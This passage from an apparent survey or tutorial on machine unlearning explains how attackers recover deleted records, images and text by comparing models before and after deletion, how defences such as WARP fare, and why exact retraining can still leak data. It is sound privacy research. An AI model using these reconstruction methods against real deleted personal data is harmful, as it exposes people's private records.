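Tran and Woo go further by trying to maximize the delay. For a loss whose curvature lies between $\mu$ and $\beta$ in every direction, they prove that the delay is at most $\beta/\mu$ times the initial excess loss on the forget set. They use this limit to justify raising that excess loss and adding noise to the weights. But a model with a high upper limit can still relearn quickly. A model that takes longer to relearn than the retrained model would also differ from it, as would one with a membership score that is too low.

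Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, also compare each model with a retrained one, but their attack uses no real images. It generates random points in the network's feature space, selects some of them using the network's uncertainty, and adjusts only the final layer. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery of the forgotten class, but only some allowed more than the retrained model did. For the others, the recovery may reflect general features that any good network learns. Dehghani and colleagues do not claim to reconstruct training images.

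### Whether a small weight distance prevents relearning

For a fixed fine-tuning procedure, two models with nearby weights will behave similarly at first. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a step can increase the distance between two models by a factor of at most $1+\eta\beta$, provided both train on the same data in the same order. After $T$ steps,

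$$\lVert\theta_u^{(T)}-\theta_r^{(T)}\rVert_2\le(1+\eta\beta)^T\,\lVert\theta_u-\theta_r\rVert_2 .$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=10$, the factor is 1.1 per step and almost 14,000 after 100 steps, so an initial weight distance of 0.001 could grow to about 14. For a convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the distance cannot grow. A small weight distance therefore limits relearning well in simple models, but in deep networks this worst-case limit soon becomes too loose to be useful.

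The failures described here do not test that limit, because the unlearned models were not close to retrained ones. Chen and colleagues used RMU to unlearn 1% of the biographies in the 1-billion-weight model. The weights of the original and retrained models were 2.78 apart, and RMU moved the weights by only 0.28. By the triangle inequality, the unlearned model was still at least 2.50 from the retrained one, so RMU had closed no more than about a tenth of the gap. Fine-tuning on retained biographies alone then raised the unlearned model's extraction strength from 0.15 to 0.43, while the retrained model's stayed at 0.07.

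FRP, the most resistant method in the same comparison, ended much further from the retrained model. Unlearning 10% of the biographies with FRP moved the weights by 111, while the original model was 3.3 away from the retrained model. FRP's weight distance was therefore at least 108, more than thirty times the original model's.

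## What an attacker can recover when the retrained weights are matched exactly

If the clinic fully retrains the network and releases the result, the released network is its own reference. The weight distance is then zero, and premises 1 and 2 cannot fail. Only premise 3, that the retrained model leaks nothing about the forget set, can still fail. Whether it holds depends on what else the attacker has and what the retain set contains.

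### Subtracting one model from another

The simplest model is an average. A hospital publishes the mean of some measurement over 100 people, which is 50.4. One of them asks for deletion, so the hospital recomputes the mean from the other 99 and publishes 50.0. This is exact retraining. Anyone who saw both figures can calculate

$$100\times 50.4-99\times 50.0=5040-4950=90,$$

which is the deleted person's value. The new mean alone says nothing about the 90, because the hospital computed it without that value. The old mean alone says little, because it mixes the 90 with 99 other unknown values.

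Rounding gives some protection. If the hospital publishes one decimal place, the true value could be between about 80 and 100, but a second decimal place narrows this to between 89 and 91. A larger dataset doesn't protect the value if the hospital publishes enough digits. With 20,000 people, deleting the same value would move the mean by only 0.002, but the attacker could still recover it by multiplying the change by 20,000 instead of 100.

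Linear regression leaks in the same way. Let $x$ be the deleted person's inputs and $y$ the outcome. Let $C$ be the sum of $x_ix_i^\top$ over all the training examples, plus any penalty term, and let $b$ be the sum of $x_iy_i$. The original weights solve $C\theta_o=b$, and the retrained weights solve $(C-xx^\top)\theta_r=b-xy$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$C(\theta_o-\theta_r)=(y-x\cdot\theta_r)\,x.$$

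The right-hand side is the deleted person's inputs multiplied by a single number, the retrained model's error on that person. The mean is the special case with one input that always equals 1. In that case, $C$ is 100, the weights differ by 0.4, and the error is $90-50=40$.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) turns this equation into an attack. The attacker has the weights of both models and a sample of other people from the same population, but not the training data or any information about the deleted person. The attacker uses the sample to estimate $C$. Most regressions include a constant input of 1, so dividing the left-hand side by the entry for that input removes the unknown error. For example, if the left-hand side is (6, 2) and the second entry belongs to the constant, dividing by 2 gives (3, 1), so the person's other input was 3.

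The attack almost perfectly recovered deleted records from ridge regressions that predicted income from US census survey data for three states and were fully retrained after each deletion. These models explained only 28% to 31% of the variation in income. LiRA, a strong membership attack, did little better than guessing who was in the training set when run with 64 shadow models against linear models trained on the same data. So a model that resists a strong membership attack can still expose a person's whole record when that person asks for it to be deleted.

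For other loss functions the relation is approximate. With $n$ training examples and $H$ the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

$$nH(\theta_o-\theta_r)\approx-\nabla\ell(\theta_o;x,y).$$

The weight difference is therefore roughly the deleted example's gradient multiplied by the inverse of $H$. An attacker who estimates $H$ from public data can multiply the difference by that estimate to approximate the gradient. In a linear image classifier, the gradient is a multiple of the image, so the attacker can recover the image directly. If the classifier works on fixed features of the image, the attacker recovers the features and then searches for an image that would produce them.

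Bertran and colleagues recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 images in this way from classifiers that labelled only about half of new images correctly. The approximation sometimes greatly weakens the attack. Against support vector machines trained on random features of the income data, the attack did about as well as a crude baseline that picks the public record whose prediction changed most.

These models have one best set of weights for a given dataset, so the original and retrained weights differ only because of the deletion. Two training runs of a deep network also differ for many reasons unrelated to the patient, and multiplying by $H$ would not separate her contribution from the rest. So the attack is most relevant to owners who, as is common, keep a pretrained feature extractor fixed and retrain only the final layer.

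### Comparing the answers

An attacker who cannot see any weights can still compare the models' answers before and after unlearning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed this in their 2021 paper *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, which they describe as the first study of leakage caused by unlearning. Their attacker queries both models with a target example to find out whether the owner deleted it.

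Suppose the clinic's original network gives the patient's photograph a 92% probability of melanoma, and the retrained one gives it 85%. Many photographs that the network never trained on would score as high, so neither number is remarkable by itself. But if unrelated photographs typically change by one percentage point between versions, a seven-point drop stands out.

The attacker learns what a typical change looks like by training shadow models, deleting examples from them by the owner's method, and recording the outputs before and after. The attacker then trains a classifier to separate deleted examples from examples that were never in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier worked best on the difference between the two outputs when the models generalised well, and on both outputs together when the models were overfitted.

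The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random deleted example above a random example that neither model trained on, so guessing gives 0.5. On a decision tree that generalised well, an ordinary membership attack on the original model scored close to 0.5, while the attack using both the original and retrained models scored 0.89. In 85% of cases, the attacker was more confident of the right answer with both models than with the original alone.

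The owner can make this comparison harder. Releasing only the predicted label stopped the attack, as did differential privacy and temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident the outputs are. Releasing only the highest probability did not stop it, because that probability still changes when the owner deletes the example.

### Extracting text after exact unlearning

Language models give the attacker many more numbers to compare, because they assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to extract the deleted text itself. Their attacker has either the weights or the token scores of the model from before and after the deletion. The attacker may have saved the original model's scores during an earlier extraction attempt. The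 attacker also knows the beginning of each deleted passage, usually the first half, and tries to generate the rest.

Write $p_o$ and $p_r$ for the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to the next token. The attack scores each candidate by

$$\log q=\log p_r+w\,(\log p_o-\log p_r),$$

where $w$ is greater than 1. This starts from the retrained model and goes past the original in the direction that training on the deleted text had moved it.

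Suppose a deleted medical note continued "the patient takes methotrexate". The original model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.40 and "methotrexate" 0.30, while the retrained model gives them 0.45 and 0.10. An attacker using only the original model would guess ibuprofen. With $w=2$, the score $q$ is proportional to $p_o^2/p_r$, which is 0.36 for ibuprofen and 0.90 for methotrexate, so the attack correctly selects methotrexate.

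The formula can give very rare tokens misleadingly high scores. For example, a nonsense token with probabilities of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-15}$ would score 10, higher than both drugs. The attack therefore discards any token whose probability under the original model is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability, by default a hundred-thousandth.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on three collections of text. For exact unlearning, they went back to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned again without a random 10% of the text. The table shows how often they could complete a deleted passage word for word using each source of information.

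| Deleted text | Model | Retrained alone | Original alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles (MUSE) | Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Fictional authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Fictional authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

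An attacker with only the retrained model recovered almost nothing, as premise 3 predicts. Much of the recovered text could be extracted from the original model alone, especially for the news articles, where the original Llama 2 already reproduced 38.4% of the passages. The difference between the last two columns is the amount that unlearning added. It was largest for Phi-1.5, at 12.3 percentage points on both the news articles and the biology papers, and it nearly tripled the success rate on the biology papers.

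The gain also shrank when Wu and colleagues trained the original model for longer, because an attacker can extract more text from that model alone when it has memorised more. The best value of $w$, which a real attacker would have to estimate, also depends on how much the model has memorised.

They repeated the test on 1,000 synthetic medical notes, with an attacker who might know a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. Exact recovery was 14% with the original model alone, 21% with both models and zero with the retrained model alone. If the forget set was again a tenth of the data, the increase from 14% to 21% is only seven notes, so its size is uncertain.

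Two attempted defences did not help much. Adding unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times as much as the owner had deleted, reduced extraction only slightly. Adding noise to each training step reduced it more, but enough noise to bring extraction down to about the level possible with the original model alone left the new model barely more useful on the retained text than the pretrained model. Changes to the new model can't be expected to reduce extraction below that level, because the attacker still has the original.

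### Hiding the difference

WARP is a defence against attackers who hold both models, although Maheri and colleagues tested it only on approximate unlearning. They argue that an unlearned model's closeness to the original helps these attackers. When an approximate method takes a few small steps, it computes every gradient near the original weights. The total change is then close to the mixture of gradients described earlier,

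$$\theta_u-\theta_o\approx-\eta\,(g_r-\alpha g_f),$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient on some retained examples, $g_f$ is the gradient on the forgotten one, $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the forgetting. After a longer journey, the gradients would have changed along the way and the mixture would be harder to take apart.

The paper's reconstruction attack separates the forgotten photograph's gradient from the retained data's gradient by direction. If the retained gradients all lie along the first axis and the mixture is (5, 2), then removing the first axis leaves (0, 2), which can only come from the forgotten photograph. In practice, the attacker uses a small sample of training data to find the main gradient directions of both models. Directions that are still prominent in the unlearned model probably belong to the retained data, so the attacker removes them and keeps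 those that were prominent only in the original model.

WARP makes extra weight changes during unlearning that are meant to preserve the network's useful behaviour. These changes shrink the gradients of the forgotten examples and move the weights further from their original values. One version uses exact symmetries, such as rescaling a hidden unit. The other preserves behaviour only on the retain set. Suppose a unit computes $2a+3b$, and $b$ is zero for every retained photograph. Changing the 3 to 50 doesn't affect the unit's output for those photographs, but it may change the output for the patient's photograph.

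If the owner applies an exact symmetry to the weights after unlearning, an attacker who sees only outputs can recover just as much as before, because every output stays the same. Any benefit against such attackers has to come from changes that alter the outputs on some inputs, or from a symmetry's effect on later unlearning steps.

Maheri and colleagues report that WARP reduced the attacker's advantage (the amount by which AUC exceeds 0.5) by up to 64% when the attacker saw only outputs and by up to 92% when the attacker had the weights. The 64% is for NegGrad+, whose AUC fell from 0.545 to 0.516, so the attack was already weak before WARP was applied. The 92% is for PGU, a method based on gradient projection, whose AUC fell from 0.659 to 0.533. By the formula that gives the 64%, this is a reduction of 79%, not 92%.

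WARP reduced the success of other attacks much less. An attacker with access to the weights of bad-teacher models still achieved an AUC of 0.907 after WARP, compared with 0.938 before. For the 1% of forgotten images that PGU's networks had memorised most, the AUC of the output-based attack fell only from 0.910 to 0.875, which leaves those images badly exposed.

WARP also disrupted the reconstruction of ImageNet photographs. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, the usual measure of image fidelity, fell from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels, so the squared error per pixel roughly doubled. The reconstructions were already rough without WARP.

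### An attacker who knows about the defence

For the output-based test, Maheri and colleagues gave the attacker the defence's settings and used WARP in all the shadow models, so the reductions in that test don't depend on keeping WARP secret.

Keeping the defence secret matters more when the attacker has the weights, because an attacker who knows about the defence may be able to undo an exact symmetry. Suppose a hidden unit has an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 2, and unlearning lowers the output weight to 1.9. The defence then doubles the input weight and halves the output weight, giving 6 and 0.95. Subtracting the original weights from these gives a change of (3, −1.05), most of which comes from the defence. But this rescaling never changes the product of the two weights. An attacker who knows this can compare the products, 6 before and 5.7 after, and get the same change of −0.3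 that the attacker would have found without the defence.

Real networks have many more symmetries, and undoing a random combination of them is harder than in this example. The changes that preserve behaviour only on the retain set are not exact symmetries, so comparing products would not remove them. Maheri and colleagues also derive bounds under which added randomness raises an attacker's expected reconstruction error, and they evaluate a reconstruction attack that takes the symmetries into account. But testing against one informed attacker gives only a lower bound on what others could recover.

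WARP helps even less when the owner has retrained exactly. The attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues need only the model's outputs, which an exact symmetry does not change. Bertran and colleagues attacked regressions that have a single best set of weights, so the owner has no equivalent set to switch to.

### When the retain set still contains the text

The attacks described so far require the old model. But a retrained model alone can also reproduce deleted material if the retain set contains similar material.

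Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by retraining language models from scratch, which few unlearning studies can afford. They used the GPT-2 architecture at four sizes, up to 2.8 billion weights, and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a model on all the text.
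2. Give it the first 25 tokens of every training document and record each case in which it produces the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 documents.
3. Delete every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it on the deleted passages.

The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The share was fairly stable across model sizes.

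To find out why, Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of these passages, and found near-duplicates of every one. Typical examples were a standard definition of dyslexia and the stock wording of a website about family names, which recur across the web with small differences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another language model, also found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

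Deleting more aggressively reduces what can be recovered but removes much more of the training data. When Liu and colleagues removed every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages, and most of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. This filter discarded 31% of the training data, whereas deleting exact copies removed 0.05%.

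For the patient, the equivalent would be a fourth photograph of the same lesion, perhaps submitted by her family doctor under another file number. The clinic could delete the three photographs on its list, retrain exactly, and still have a network that recognizes her lesion. Nobody could conclude from this network that the three deleted files had been in the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish *completion* of a text from *extraction* of training data, though the distinction does little to help someone who wanted the content itself removed.

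An owner could also exploit the gap deliberately. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 altered copies of a short text, in some cases with about half the tokens replaced at random. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, but even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete the text exactly. An owner who put such copies in the retain set would pass a check that searched it for the deleted text.

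### Exposing the people who stay

Exact retraining can also make the model reveal more about other people. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and found that a new layer of previously safe examples became vulnerable to the same attack. They warn that unlearning could harm the privacy of other users.

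The memorisation score introduced earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose two patients, Anna and Beth, have the same rare kind of lesion. A network trained on both photographs classifies Beth's correctly 95% of the time, and one trained on Anna's but not Beth's does so 85% of the time. Beth's score is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. Anna then asks for deletion. After her photograph is removed, a network trained on Beth's classifies it correctly 90% of the time, and one trained on neither does so 20% of the time. Beth's score is now 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, even though the clinic retrained perfectly.

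Carlini and colleagues removed a whole layer of outliers at once, so their result does not show that a single deletion usually has an effect this large. The risk is greatest when nearly all members of a group that shares an unusual trait are deleted together and only one or two remain.

### Requests that carry information forward

People may also decide what to delete after looking at a published model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many earlier deletion guarantees assume requests are independent of the randomness used in training. These guarantees can fail outright when requests depend on what the owner has published.

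One exact method splits the data into parts and trains a small model on each. If the published models reveal which part each record is in, and everyone in the first part then asks for deletion, that part will be empty, whereas fresh retraining would have spread the remaining records across all the parts. The method, though exact for ordinary requests, then no longer gives the same distribution of models as retraining.

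Full retraining avoids that failure, but *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that adaptive deletion requests can encode a deleted record in the remaining data, which makes closeness to a retrained model an unreliable test of deletion.

Suppose a hospital publishes the mean of 100 records. One belongs to a patient, two come from a partner clinic and have the values 10 and 30, and the other 97 average 50. The partner works out from an earlier release whether the patient has melanoma. It withdraws the 10 if she does and the 30 if she doesn't. The patient then asks for deletion, and the hospital recomputes the mean from the remaining 98 records. The new mean is 4,880/98, or about 49.8, if she has melanoma, and 4,860/98, or about 49.6, if she doesn't. Anyone who knows the partner's rule and the other values can work out her diagnosis from the new mean without having seen the old one.

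A malicious partner could simply tell people the diagnosis, but the same thing can happen without malice, for instance if relatives withdraw their own records after a published model reveals that the patient has a hereditary disease. The hospital has retrained exactly on the current retain set, but her record affected which records that set contains.

*Forget Unlearning* therefore proposes a stricter comparison. The result of unlearning must be hard to distinguish from the output of a process that never saw the deleted record or any request the record influenced.

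### What unlearning promises

A defender of retraining can reply that most of these cases fall outside the purpose of unlearning. Unlearning is meant only to remove a training example's influence on the new model, not to recall old copies, delete other people's records or protect people whose data remains in the training set.

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) observe in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* that retraining is a reasonable privacy goal only if the deleted data and the remaining data have little information in common. They also argue that matching the retrained model can be more than privacy requires. Suppose the clinic trains on a random 5,000 of its 20,000 photographs and discards the rest. If it later deletes one of the 5,000 and retrains on the other 4,999, the result differs from a fresh run, which would draw a new 5,000. Yet an attacker who sees only the new network and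 the stored photographs learns nothing about the deleted one.

The two-model attacks do not break the narrower promise. The new mean would have been 50.0 whether the deleted value was 90 or 10, and the attacker found the 90 only by also using the old mean. But the second release made the subtraction possible, so honouring the request left that person worse off than ignoring it would have. To prevent this, the hospital would have needed to add calibrated noise to the releases, including the one it published before anyone asked for deletion.

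Near-duplicates do not break the guarantee either, since the retrained language model would have completed the passage even if the deleted copy had never existed. The onion effect also leaves the guarantee intact, because Beth's photograph is still in the training data with her consent, and the clinic made her no promise when Anna left.

Adaptive requests break the guarantee. The new mean is 49.8 or 49.6 depending on the patient's diagnosis, so her record still influences the model even though the hospital has retrained without it.

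A milder version of the same problem is probably common. In their experiments, Bertran and colleagues chose the strength of the regression penalty using all the records and kept it fixed for retraining, because they considered this more realistic. The retrained model therefore still depended slightly on the deleted person's record. One record among thousands will rarely change the penalty by much, but a weight distance of zero would not rule out this influence, because the retrained model uses the same penalty.
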